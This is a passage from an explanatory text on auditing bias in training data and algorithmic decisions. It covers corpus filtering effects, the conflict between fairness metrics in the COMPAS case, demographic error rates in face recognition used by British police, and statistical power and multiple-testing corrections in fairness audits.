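Auditors search text for words, since it has no faces to label. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) counts phrases in two open text collections, the Pile and Dolma, using a public search index. The index distinguishes capital from lowercase letters and straight from curly apostrophes, so the study looked up every variant and added the counts. An audit that counts "she's" would need to do the same.

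Pronoun counts show roughly how often men and women are mentioned, but they don't connect a pronoun to a role. "The nurse told him to wait" contains "nurse" and "him", but the nurse may be a woman. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026) therefore uses two steps to examine about 2.1 million instruction-response pairs from the training of OLMo 3, an open language model. The first step counts male and female nouns and pronouns. The second finds every text that mentions one of 15 occupations and uses a classifier to label the gender that the text gives the person in that job.

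Words for groups can also be ambiguous. For *Who's in and who's out?*, Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024) searched picture captions for identity terms. They had to drop "white" and "black" because the words mostly described clothes.

An auditor can also learn little from a mention about the text's viewpoint or who wrote it. A page about gay people may come from a gay writer, a preacher or a court reporter. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, studied C4, a collection of 365 million English web documents that Google researchers built to train language models. They looked at words with a positive or negative tone in paragraphs that mention an ethnic group. Of these words, 73.2% were positive around "Jewish" and 65.7% around "Arab". The difference disappeared in articles from Al Jazeera. Two collections could therefore mention Arabs equally often but describe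 them quite differently, depending on which websites they draw on.

Dodge and colleagues thought it neither feasible nor ethical to guess each author's identity, so they measured dialect. They used a classifier trained on 60 million tweets that had been matched by location to census figures on race. It classified 97.8% of C4 documents as White-aligned English, 0.07% as African American English and 0.09% as Hispanic-aligned English.

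A text's dialect doesn't establish who wrote it either, and the classifier is poor at recognizing African American English. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) ran it on 12 open collections, then asked three native speakers of the dialect to read some of the C4 texts it had picked out. The readers found features of the dialect in 44.7% of the texts that the classifier gave a 50 to 60% probability of being in the dialect, but in only 23.0% of those it scored above 90%. Many of the false matches were lists of search terms and names of artists such as Lil Wayne.

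Even among texts in the standard version of C4 that did have features of the dialect, the readers thought 51% were unlikely to come from a native speaker. Most of those seemed to be machine-generated, and others seemed to come from companies imitating the dialect in their marketing. The 0.07% is therefore probably too high an estimate of how much of C4 is Black Americans' own writing, though the classifier may also have missed some. It can't be used to count Black authors, because most of their published writing may be in standard English.

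Some websites identify their creators. For *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) collected 10.3 million sites with an "about" page and extracted the creators' occupations and locations. They left out race and gender, which people seldom state on such pages and the researchers would have had to guess. About three-quarters of the sites belonged to organisations, to which race and gender don't apply.

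### Who remains after filtering

Developers discard much of what they collect from the web, so an auditor who counts only the finished dataset can't tell whether a group's text was scarce to begin with or whether a filter removed it. Dodge and colleagues could tell for C4 because they recreated it without one of its filters, which removed any document containing a word from a list of "bad" words. This filter removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. Deas and colleagues later published counts that imply a 37% loss for African American English. That is close enough to suggest that the finding is sound, although both teams relied on the same weak classifier.

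The list was also more likely to remove documents that mention sexual orientation than documents that mention race. Dodge and colleagues read a sample of 50 removed documents that mention "lesbian" or "gay". Most were the kind of material the list was meant to remove, but 22% of the "lesbian" documents and 36% of the "gay" ones were neither offensive nor sexual. These included pages about same-sex marriage, which a filter for pornography shouldn't remove.

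Newer filters use classifiers rather than word lists, and many select for "quality" rather than screen out offensive text. Deas and colleagues tested 16 of them on web text, and 13 were more likely to remove African American English than White mainstream English. Lucy and colleagues tested ten filters on their set of websites and found that the quality filters mostly select by topic. A filter modelled on GPT-3's removed a third of the pages by home inspectors when they used it to remove the lowest-scoring tenth of all pages. When they kept only the top tenth, it kept 38% of the pages by news correspondents.

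Language filters had a clearer geographical effect. One program for detecting English was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from Eastern Asia as a page from Northern Europe, even though every page in the study had already passed another English test. Some pages contained a translation beside the English text, and others had foreign names that caused the software to misjudge them. Asian pages still scored lowest on all the language filters after the researchers controlled for topic and length.

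Filtering can raise or lower the smaller group's share of the data. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) tested seven filters on web pages that mention people listed in Wikidata, a public database. It concludes that filtering affects women most, which is true of the word lists and toxicity classifiers it tested. For example, a list of sexual words removed 4.2% of the sentences that mention Western women and 2.3% of those that mention Western men. But a quality filter that favours pages popular on Reddit removed 33.1% of the sentences that mention Western women and 44.6% of those that mention Western men. Women made up 21.5% of the people mentioned before filtering. The published removal rates imply that the word list lowers this to 21.2% and the quality filter raises it to 24.7%.

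A high removal rate can also mislead an auditor who overlooks which texts it covers. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) reports that, among sentences that had already triggered at least one of the study's four filters, the same list of sexual words flagged 76.8% of those about transgender people and 48.5% of those about cisgender (non-transgender) people. The comparison suggests that the list treats the two groups differently, but it does not mean that the list removes three-quarters of everything written about transgender people.

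Two linguistics students in that study judged 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those the filters flagged. The researchers chose sentences on which the automatic systems tended to disagree, so the filters' usual error rate may be lower. The students agreed on 85% of sentences, but their kappa was only 0.46 because two people who keep nearly everything will often agree by chance.

Image datasets are usually filtered with CLIP, which scores how well a picture matches its caption. LAION-400M includes only pairs that scored high enough. Hong and colleagues applied this kind of filter to 12.8 million pairs from DataComp, a similar collection, and kept the top 30%. To measure the effect on gender, they ran Amazon's face-analysis software on a sample and used the 11,000 pictures with exactly one face. Male faces outnumbered female ones by 42.1% before filtering and by 63.9% afterwards.

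That large change came from a difference of only 3.8 percentage points between the shares of men's and women's pictures that passed the filter. The published figures imply that about 28.6% of men's pictures passed and 24.8% of women's. The ratio of men to women was therefore 1.421 before filtering and 1.421 × 28.6 / 24.8 = 1.639 after. Hong and colleagues use the term *exclusion amplification* for cases where a filter removes a larger share of a group that was already scarce.

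The pattern for race was different. The researchers grouped faces by similarity to photographs of people who had reported their race. Pictures grouped as Black passed the filter most often and those grouped as Asian least often, while White faces were the majority both before and after filtering. Captions with words such as "lesbian" or "transgender" passed less often than those with other identity terms, although CLIP was not designed to detect offensive content. Hong and colleagues point out that the filter may be reacting to something else that differs between groups, such as how carefully captions on websites are written. The filtered data are more skewed either way, but the remedy would depend on the cause.

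### When the developer does not disclose the data

Most leading developers release neither their data nor their filters. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and datasets and found less disclosure in the recent ones. The reports for GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3 did not mention filtering out harmful content, and Google's report on the Gemma models described its filter only in general terms.

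When a model's training data is hidden, an auditor can count who appears in a similar open dataset instead. This is reasonable up to a point, since most developers start from the same web pages. *Apertus* (2025), the report on an open language model, describes its English web datasets as partly overlapping subsets of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. C4 and LAION-400M also come from Common Crawl.

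But datasets from the same archive can differ widely after filtering. Deas and colleagues found that the share of documents in African American English varied 200-fold, from 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu, which keeps only educational pages, to 0.18% in RedPajama-v2, which is lightly filtered. If an auditor uses just one of them to stand in for a secret dataset, the estimate could depend heavily on which one, so it is better to count in several and report the range. Even a closely related dataset gives only approximate figures. *Who Put the I in AI?* uses a version of Dolma to estimate the contents of OLMo 2's training data, and warns that the real mixture was different.

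If the developer has described its filters, the auditor can rebuild them and run them on public web pages, as Lucy and colleagues did. The auditor can then estimate which groups each filter removes, but not how many people from each group are in the final data. Lucy and colleagues also tested each filter separately, although developers apply several in a row.

The developer could also do the counting and publish only the totals, which is useful if outsiders can check the method. Girrbach and colleagues cite a 2024 study that labelled gender and profession in a billion image-text pairs from WebLI, a dataset that Google has not released. The study did not name its classifier, so outsiders cannot repeat the count or estimate its errors. A developer that wants others to trust its totals should at least publish the categories, the classifier's error rate for each group, and the counts before and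 after each filter.

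## Measuring gaps in decisions and error rates

An auditor who has group labels and a record of a model's decisions can compare selection rates across groups. If the record also includes outcomes, such as whether a borrower repaid, the auditor can compare the model's errors too. There are several ways to compare errors, and they can lead to opposite conclusions about the same model.

Suppose a lender tests a model on 2,000 past loans, half to group A and half to group B. The model flags borrowers predicted to miss a payment, and the lender plans to refuse future applicants whom the model flags. 500 borrowers in group A and 300 in group B actually missed a payment.

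| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Missed a payment, flagged (true positives, TP) | 350 | 210 |
| Missed a payment, not flagged (false negatives, FN) | 150 | 90 |
| Paid on time, flagged (false positives, FP) | 150 | 90 |
| Paid on time, not flagged (true negatives, TN) | 350 | 610 |
| All borrowers | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The common measures all come from these counts:

| Measure | Formula | Group A | Group B | Question |
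|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | (TP + FN) / all | 50% | 30% | How many missed a payment? |
| Selection rate | (TN + FN) / all | 50% | 70% | How many would get a loan? |
| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 30% | 12.9% | Of those who paid on time, how many would the lender refuse? |
| False negative rate | FN / (FN + TP) | 30% | 30% | Of those who missed a payment, how many did the model overlook? |
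| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 70% | 70% | Of those flagged, how many missed a payment? |

Group A's impact ratio is 0.50 / 0.70, or 0.71. A model that screened job applicants at these rates would fail the four-fifths rule, which US agencies adopted for hiring in 1978. A regulator with thousands of employers to watch would choose this measure because it needs only decisions and group labels, but it doesn't account for who would have repaid.

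The ratio can also hide a large difference when a lender approves nearly everyone. If it approves 99% of one group and 90% of another, the ratio is 0.91 and the lender passes, although it refuses one group ten times as often as the other. Approval rates of 2% and 1% give a ratio of 0.5, though they are only one percentage point apart. An auditor should therefore publish the rates with the ratio, and include a significance test because the ratio does not reflect sample size.

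Reliable borrowers would choose the false positive rate, because it is their chance of being wrongly refused a loan. That chance is more than twice as high in group A as in group B. The false negative rate matters most to whoever is harmed when the model misses a case. This is the lender in lending, but the patient when a model looks for people who need extra care. Precision suits someone who acts on a flag and wants it to be equally likely to be correct in every group.

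Many models return a score rather than a flag, and people who read the scores directly would ask for *calibration by group*. A model is calibrated if, among people in group g who receive score s, a share s turn out to have the outcome:

P(outcome | score = s, group = g) = s, for every s and g

If a credit model's scores are calibrated in both groups, 20% of the borrowers with a score of 0.2 should miss a payment in each group. The health-care algorithm failed a looser version of this condition, which requires equal illness at equal scores. Calibration alone is a weak guarantee. If 50% of group A and 30% of group B miss a payment, a model that gave everyone in group A a score of 0.5 and everyone in group B a score of 0.3 would be perfectly calibrated, even though it ignored everything about a borrower except their group.

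Every measure here except the selection rate requires knowing the true outcome. A lender never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, so error rates from past loans cover only the applicants it approved.

### Why the measures conflict

The lender's model has the same precision and false negative rate for both groups, but its false positive rates differ. Tuning cannot make all three measures equal across the groups because the groups have different base rates.

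To see why, take a group of n people with base rate p. The number of true positives is n × p × (1 − FNR), where FNR is the false negative rate. If precision is PPV (for "positive predictive value"), then each true positive comes with (1 − PPV) / PPV false positives. Dividing the false positives by the n × (1 − p) people without the outcome gives the false positive rate:

FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

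If precision is 0.7 and the false negative rate is 0.3, the last two factors multiply to 0.3. In group A, p / (1 − p) is 1, so the false positive rate must be 30%. In group B, p / (1 − p) is 3/7, so the false positive rate must be 12.9%.

The lender could equalize the false positive rates, but either precision or the share of missed payments caught would fall in one group. If it raised group B's rate to 30% while still catching 70% of that group's missed payments, it would flag 210 reliable borrowers instead of 90, and precision in group B would drop to 50%. If it lowered group A's rate to 12.9% at the same precision, it would catch only 150 of that group's 500 missed payments instead of 350.

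Chouldechova published this identity in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017). Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan had proved a similar result for scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). They asked for calibration by group and for two further conditions: people without the outcome should have the same average score x in both groups, and people with it should have the same average score y. The average score in a group is then (1 − p)x + py, and calibration makes that equal to p. Rearranging gives

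x = (1 − y) × p / (1 − p)

For a base rate of 50% this means x = 1 − y, and for 30% it means x = 3/7 × (1 − y). Both equations can hold only if y is 1 and x is 0, which means the model never errs. So the three conditions are compatible only when prediction is perfect or base rates are equal. The paper also showed that even if the conditions are relaxed slightly, the model must be nearly perfect or the base rates nearly equal.

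### The dispute over COMPAS

The proofs arose from a dispute about COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. Some US courts consult it in bail and sentencing decisions. In *Machine Bias* (2016), Angwin, Larson and colleagues at the news organisation ProPublica compared the scores of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, with their arrest records over the next two years. They counted a score of 5 or more as "higher risk".

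| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Base rate (new arrest within two years) | 51.4% | 39.4% |
| False positive rate | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Precision | 63.0% | 59.1% |

ProPublica emphasised the error rates, correctly reporting that among defendants with no new arrest, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as White defendants to have received a higher-risk score. Northpointe, which made COMPAS, replied that a court needs to know what a score implies about the defendant in front of it, and pointed out, also correctly, that a higher-risk score was about equally reliable for both groups.

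The identity shows how much of the gap follows from the base rates. Across all the defendants in ProPublica's data, precision was 61% and the false negative rate was 37%. If COMPAS had matched those figures for both groups, the false positive rates would still have been about 42% for Black defendants and 26% for White defendants. That difference accounts for 16 of the 21 percentage points in the gap ProPublica found. The other 5 come from differences in how the tool performed for each group, mainly that it missed a much larger share of the White defendants who were later arrested again.

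This doesn't show that COMPAS is unbiased, because the base rates count arrests rather than crimes. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, some of the difference in base rates comes from policing, and none of the measures in the table would reveal it. ProPublica's base rates are also too high. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that the journalists had kept some reoffenders whom their own two-year rule should have excluded, which raised the overall reoffending rate from 36% to 45%. This also inflated precision, but it barely affected the false positive and false negative rates, because each is calculated only among people with the same outcome.

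### Face recognition, where testers know the right answer

Error gaps are better measured in face recognition than in any other field. Testers know whether two photographs show the same person, so the correct answer isn't in dispute. They can also run the same photographs through every company's software at every setting.

*Gender Shades* (2018), by Buolamwini and Gebru, started much of the auditing of facial recognition, although it tested software that guesses a person's gender rather than identity. The study tested products from Microsoft, IBM and Face++ on 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three Nordic countries. Error rates were at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men and as high as 34.7% for darker-skinned women. When Raji and Buolamwini tested newer versions of the three products for *Actionable Auditing* (2019), error rates for darker-skinned women had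 fallen to between 1.5% and 17%.

The trade publication Biometric Update credits *Gender Shades* with prompting the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to test facial recognition software for demographic differences (*UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*). In 2019 NIST used 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. It found that rates of false positives (matches between two different people) often differed between groups by factors of 10 to more than 100, much more than rates of false negatives (failures to match two photographs of the same person) did.

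Both rates depend on the match threshold. The software gives each pair of photographs a similarity score, and the system's operator decides how high a score counts as a match. A higher threshold produces fewer false positives and more false negatives. For *FRTE Demographics*, its current results page, NIST therefore sets each product's threshold so that the product wrongly matches 3 pairs in 100,000 overall, then compares groups at that threshold. Each pair consists of good frontal portraits of two people of the same sex, age group and region of birth.

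The two kinds of error have different causes. False negatives depend heavily on photo quality, which suffers when dark skin is poorly lit or the camera is at the wrong height for a very tall person. False positive rates differ between groups even when the photographs are excellent. One possible reason, according to NIST, is that the training images include too few people from some groups. NIST can't confirm this from its tests because they don't examine the software's inner workings.

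Large differences in error rates remain in recent face recognition software. *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026), a set of slides by the scientist who presents NIST's face tests, gives results for one product on men aged 20 to 35. The product wrongly matched about 1 in 24,000 pairs of men from Eastern Europe and 1 in 1,550 pairs from West Africa.

Those rates are for comparing one photograph with one other, as when a phone checks its owner. A police search compares one photograph with a whole database, so small chances add up. If each comparison has a false match rate f and there are N people in the database, the chance of at least one false match is

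1 − (1 − f)^N

With 1,000 people of the same group in the database, the rates on Grother's slide would give a false match in about 4% of searches for the East European men and 48% of searches for the West African men. The formula is only a guide, because some products don't search by making separate comparisons, and NIST measures those products directly. In one of these direct measurements on Grother's slides, the system returned a false match in 1 of 16 searches for East Asian women and about 1 of 1,300 for East European men.

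### The software British police use

British police search a national database of about 19 million custody photographs for faces from sources such as CCTV, phones and doorbell cameras. They make around 25,000 searches a month, according to the *Summary* (2025) published by the Home Office, the interior ministry. The Home Office commissioned a test of the search software, version 5.5 of a product by Cognitec, and the results are in the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025).

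For the test, 401 actors, extras and police cadets posed for photographs and stated their ethnicity. The laboratory searched for them among about 180,000 custody photographs, which were divided evenly among Asian, Black and White men and women. In 3,513 searches the person was in the database, so the software should have found them. In another 3,914 searches the person was not in the database, so any match was false.

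| Match threshold | Right person found | False positives: White | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

At 0.80, the rate for Black people was more than 100 times the rate for White people. At 0.70, it was only about 4 times as high, but the gap had grown from about 5 percentage points to 39. Reporting only the ratio would make the looser setting look fairer, though it is worse for everyone. The larger ratio is also imprecise because the standard error of the 0.04% rate for White people is as large as the rate itself, as would happen if only one White test subject had false matches.

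At a threshold of 0.80, the false positive rate was 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men, so the high average for Black people came almost entirely from the women.

A threshold of 0.90 removed the false positives, but the rate of missed matches then differed by race. The software found the right person in 98% of searches for Asian people, 91% for White people and 87% for Black people. In police work, this gap is probably less harmful than one in false positives, because a missed match leaves a suspect unidentified, while a false match can make a suspect of someone in the database who has no connection to the case.

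An investigator would want to know how often a match is right (its precision), which depends on how often the person sought is in the database. If that is the case in one search in ten, the rates for women at 0.80 imply that a match would be right about 99% of the time when the person sought is White and about 53% when she is Black.

The mix of people police search for also affects which groups are falsely matched. The National Physical Laboratory recalculated its results at a threshold of 0.70, as if searches followed arrest numbers for England and Wales. Black women then made up 9% of the top false matches, compared with 37% when it searched for every group equally often. The laboratory concluded that who is searched for can affect fairness more than the algorithm does. But Black women accounted for only about 1% of the arrests it used, so their share of the false matches was still about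 nine times their share of the searches. White men accounted for 69% of the arrests and 29% of the false matches.

Results for live face recognition, which compares passers-by with a watchlist, also depend on the threshold. The laboratory's 2023 test of NeoFace, the system London's police used, found no statistically significant differences between groups at 0.6 or above, according to MCTD, a research centre in Cambridge. At 0.58 and below, Black people had significantly more false positives than Asian or White people, ID Tech Wire reported. Science & Technology in Policing's *Fairness and Accuracy of Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition Algorithm* reports that a newer system from Corsight showed no significant differences at 55 and 63, two of the three settings considered for fairness. False positives are so rare at strict settings that a test of this size could miss a real difference.

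### What changed after publication

Before the Home Office published the Cognitec results in December 2025, police chiefs had tried a stricter threshold and abandoned it. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that the stricter threshold cut the share of searches with a potential match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the chiefs reversed the decision a month later.

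The Home Office and the police chiefs would not tell the reporters which threshold was now in force. The Home Office's summary says the system correctly finds over 99% of people at the police setting. This suggests a threshold of about 0.80 or lower, because only those thresholds achieve that rate in the laboratory's results. The data-protection regulator, the ICO, learned of the bias only the week before it responded. Its deputy commissioner called this disappointing in the *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025).

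The Home Office's remedy is new software from Idemia. In the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025), the software made no mistakes of either kind for any group at thresholds from 3052 to 3981 (its scores use a different scale). This is the exception Kleinberg and colleagues allowed for, in which the measures don't conflict because prediction is perfect. Even at a looser setting, where 2% of searches gave a false match, the rates were 3.8% for Black women and 1.1% for White women, a far smaller gap than Cognitec's.

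But the test used mostly sharp photographs, while police often have a blurred frame from a camera. The test database was also about a hundredth the size of the real one, and a larger database gives more chances of a false match. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) describes the new algorithm as "proven to be highly accurate and without bias". The test results support that claim for good photographs searched against a database of 180,000 at a well-chosen threshold.

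Police forces will be able to use it from 2027. Until then, the main protection is human review. A trained operator and an investigating officer must both check any match from the national database. Grother points out that people are poor at matching faces they don't know. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States that involved a mistaken match. One of those arrested, Porcha Woodruff, was eight months pregnant when police held her for 11 hours over a carjacking, although the suspect in the video was visibly not pregnant.

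Police inspectors examined the British checks at the Home Office's request and reported in November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) reports that some investigators did not know that a match was only a lead and not evidence, and that the software was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities.

The Home Office announced that month that it would require independent bias tests of such technology and create a watchdog that could seek court orders against forces that break the rules. The power to stop a force may matter more than the extra tests. Wilding and Boffey report that police kept using the software after the Home Office's own tests found more false positives among women in 2022.

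## Sample sizes, pooled results and chance findings

Part of any gap that an audit measures is due to chance. An employer who treats two groups exactly alike will still rarely select the same percentage of each, and the percentages can differ more when the groups are smaller. An auditor therefore has to check whether a gap is larger than chance alone would usually produce.

The standard check for selection rates is the two-proportion z-test, which Bommasani and colleagues used on the pymetrics records:

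z = (s₁ − s₂) / √[ p(1 − p) × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂) ]

Here s₁ and s₂ are the two groups' selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people in each group, and p is the selection rate of both groups combined. The bottom of the fraction is the *standard error*, the typical size of a gap that comes from luck. By convention, a gap is statistically significant if z is at least 1.96 in either direction, because luck alone produces a gap that large 5% of the time. The *p-value* is the probability that luck alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed.

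Suppose an employer selects 60% of one group and 45% of another, with 100 people in each. The pooled selection rate p is 0.525, the standard error is √(0.525 × 0.475 × 0.02) = 0.0706, and z is 0.15 / 0.0706 = 2.12. The p-value is 0.03, so the gap is significant at the 5% level. With 40 people in each group, the standard error rises to 0.112 and z falls to 1.34. If the underlying selection rates were equal, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 18% of the time. The impact ratio is 0.75 in both cases, so both fall below the four-fifths threshold, although only the first gap is statistically significant.

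A *confidence interval* is more informative than a yes or no, because it gives the range of true gaps that fit the data. The 95% interval for the difference between two selection rates is

(s₁ − s₂) ± 1.96 × √[ s₁(1 − s₁)/n₁ + s₂(1 − s₂)/n₂ ]

| Selection rates | People per group | z | Interval for the gap, in points | Impact ratio | Interval for the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% and 45% | 40 | 1.34 | −7 to 37 | 0.75 | 0.49 to 1.15 |
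| 60% and 45% | 100 | 2.12 | 1 to 29 | 0.75 | 0.57 to 0.98 |
| 58.3% and 52.5% | 10,000 | 8.25 | 4.4 to 7.2 | 0.90 | 0.88 to 0.92 |

With 100 people per group, the employer probably selects the two groups at different rates, but the true ratio could be above or below 0.8. The last row uses the overall pymetrics rates for White and Black applicants. Chance can't explain the 5.8-point gap between them, yet the rates comfortably pass the four-fifths rule. With enough records, almost any gap becomes statistically significant, so someone still has to judge whether a gap of 5.8 points matters.

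Under the US hiring guidelines, a smaller gap can count as adverse impact if it is significant "in both statistical and practical terms" (Equal Employment Opportunity Commission [EEOC], 2024). A larger gap may not count if it is based on small numbers. The EEOC, which enforces the law on job discrimination, gives the example in its *Questions & Answers* of an employer who hires 16 of 80 White applicants and 3 of 20 Black applicants. The Black hiring rate is 0.75 times the White rate, but it would have been the higher one if the employer had hired one more Black applicant in place of a White one.

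The same document explains why the guidelines don't rely mainly on significance tests. In a small sample, a test will usually fail to confirm even a large real difference. The EEOC is now preparing to rescind the guidelines, though small samples will pose the same problem under any rule that replaces them. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal went to the White House for review, and the National Law Review notes that the agency's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026.

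### How large a gap an audit can miss

The *power* of a test is its chance of detecting a real gap. If the true rates for two groups are 60% and 45%, an audit with 100 people per group has a 57% chance of a significant result, and one with 40 has a 27% chance. An auditor needs about 170 people per group to reach 80% power, the usual target.

Turning the calculation around gives the *minimum detectable effect*, which is the smallest true gap that the test would flag 80% of the time:

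minimum detectable effect ≈ 2.8 × √[ p(1 − p) × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂) ]

The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96 for significance and 0.84 for 80% power. For selection rates near 50%, the minimum detectable difference is about 31 percentage points with 40 people per group, 20 points with 100, 6 points with 1,000 and 2 points with 10,000. When the groups differ in size, the smaller one sets the limit. With 40 people in one group and 1,000 in the other, the minimum is 23 points, and raising the larger group to a million lowers it only to 22.

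Error rates need more data than selection rates, because each error rate is calculated from only some of the people in a group. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, point out that a gap in true positive rates depends on the number of true cases in the smaller group. If a hospital tests a model on 400 patients from a minority and 10% of them have the disease, its estimate of how often the model misses the disease is based on 40 people.

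Roy and colleagues built an artificial set of patient records with gaps of known origin and audited it across 15 attributes, such as race, income and housing. The size of an attribute's gap was only moderately related to how often the gap reached significance (a rank correlation of 0.56). The relationship was stronger when the gap was divided by that attribute's minimum detectable effect (0.78). An auditor who ranks problems by how often they reach significance may therefore be ranking them partly by sample size.

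When an audit finds no gap, Roy and colleagues note at least three possible explanations: there is no gap, the auditor looked at the wrong features, or the group was too small. Low statistical power could also explain why studies of similar software disagree. *Toward Sufficient Statistical Power in Algorithmic Bias Assessment* (2025) raises this possibility for education research, where test sets rarely exceed 2,000 observations, and recommends calculating power before the study starts.

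Few audits report what they could have missed. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), which tests language models on pairs of inputs, reports a minimum detectable effect of about 4 to 5 points with 1,000 to 2,000 pairs and a strict correction for multiple testing. The 52 biases it found averaged 3.4 points, which is below that threshold, so it probably missed others of that size. The concepts it didn't flag may still be sources of bias.

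### Small groups at the intersection of attributes

Auditors often divide people by several attributes at once to catch problems that affect only one combination, but each division shrinks the groups and raises the minimum detectable effect. If an auditor has 2,000 applicants, spread evenly, comparing men with women leaves 1,000 people in each group and a minimum detectable effect of 6 points. Dividing them further into five racial groups leaves 200 per group and a minimum of 14 points, and adding four age bands leaves 50 per group and a minimum of 28 points.

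*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) defines the "resolution limit" as the point at which the uncertainty in a group's gap exceeds the gap itself. Developers who train a model to remove every measured gap beyond that point waste some of its capacity on correcting differences that arose by chance.

Small groups also distort the impact ratio, because it compares each group with the most-selected one. If an employer gives everyone in eight groups of 40 a 50% chance of being selected, the highest group selection rate will be about 61% on average and the lowest about 39%. The ratio between them is 0.63, although the employer treated everyone alike.

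The pymetrics results show signs of this effect. When the researchers divided the racial groups by sex, the average impact ratio for White applicants fell from 0.96 to 0.92 for men and 0.91 for women, even though White men and White women each had nearly the same selection rate as White applicants overall. For Black applicants, the share of applications that went to positions with adverse impact rose from 25.87% to 35.43% for men and 43.84% for women. Some of that rise may be real, but some probably comes from comparing each group with the highest selection rate among more, smaller groups.

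The EEOC does not require employers to compare subgroups defined by both race and sex. It reasons that a neutral procedure with no adverse impact by race or by sex is unlikely to have an adverse impact on a subgroup. That may usually be true, but a procedure that favoured Black men and White women over everyone else could show no gap by race or by sex.

### Correcting for many tests

When there is no real gap, a test at the 5% level raises a false alarm one time in 20. An auditor who runs 26 independent tests on a model that treats every group alike has a 74% chance of at least one false alarm. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) simulates audits of 26 groups, including the case where the model treats them all alike and every flag is a false alarm.

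The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. It makes even one false alarm unlikely, but it also misses many real gaps. Most recent audits use the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which tolerates a few false alarms as long as they are a small share of the flags. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) sets out the steps:

1. Sort the p-values from the m tests from smallest to largest.
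2. Find the largest rank k whose p-value is no more than (k / m) × 0.05.
3. Flag the groups with ranks 1 to k.

Here is the procedure with invented p-values for ten groups:

| Rank | p-value | Limit | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.010 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.016 | 0.015 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.020 | Yes |
| 5 | 0.028 | 0.025 | No |
| 6 | 0.041 | 0.030 | No |
| 7 | 0.049 | 0.035 | No |
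| 8 | 0.200 | 0.040 | No |
| 9 | 0.450 | 0.045 | No |
| 10 | 0.800 | 0.050 | No |

The p-value at rank 4 is the last one within its limit, so the procedure flags the first four groups, including the group at rank 3, whose p-value is slightly over its limit. The auditor would have flagged seven groups with no correction and only two with Bonferroni.

*Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (2023) proves that, in large samples, no more than 5% of the flags will be false alarms on average if the groups don't overlap. This limit also holds for overlapping groups, such as women and Black women, if the outcome is yes or no. An auditor who doesn't know in advance which groups to test can use half the records to look for groups with large gaps and the other half to test them.

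The same paper tests whether a gap exceeds a chosen tolerance, rather than whether it exceeds zero. This avoids flagging trivial gaps that become statistically significant in large samples. If a regulator tolerates 5 points, the 5.8-point gap with 10,000 people per group is 0.8 points over the tolerance. Its standard error is 0.7, so z is only 1.14. The data show that there is a gap, but they don't establish that it is more than 5 points.

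### How pooling hides gaps and creates them

More data don't help if the auditor pools records that should be analyzed separately. In the earlier warehouse and finance example, a z-test on either job gives 5.8, which is overwhelming evidence of a gap. But the two gaps are in opposite directions, so they cancel in the pooled figures and z is exactly 0, as it would be even with a million applicants in the same proportions.

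Pooling can also create a gap where none exists. Suppose a system recommends 80% of all warehouse applicants and 20% of all finance applicants, whatever their race:

| | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 80 of 100 (80%) | 240 of 300 (80%) |
| Finance | 60 of 300 (20%) | 20 of 100 (20%) |
| Both jobs | 140 of 400 (35%) | 260 of 400 (65%) |

The pooled impact ratio is 0.54 and z is 8.5 only because more of the Black applicants applied for the job that was harder to get.

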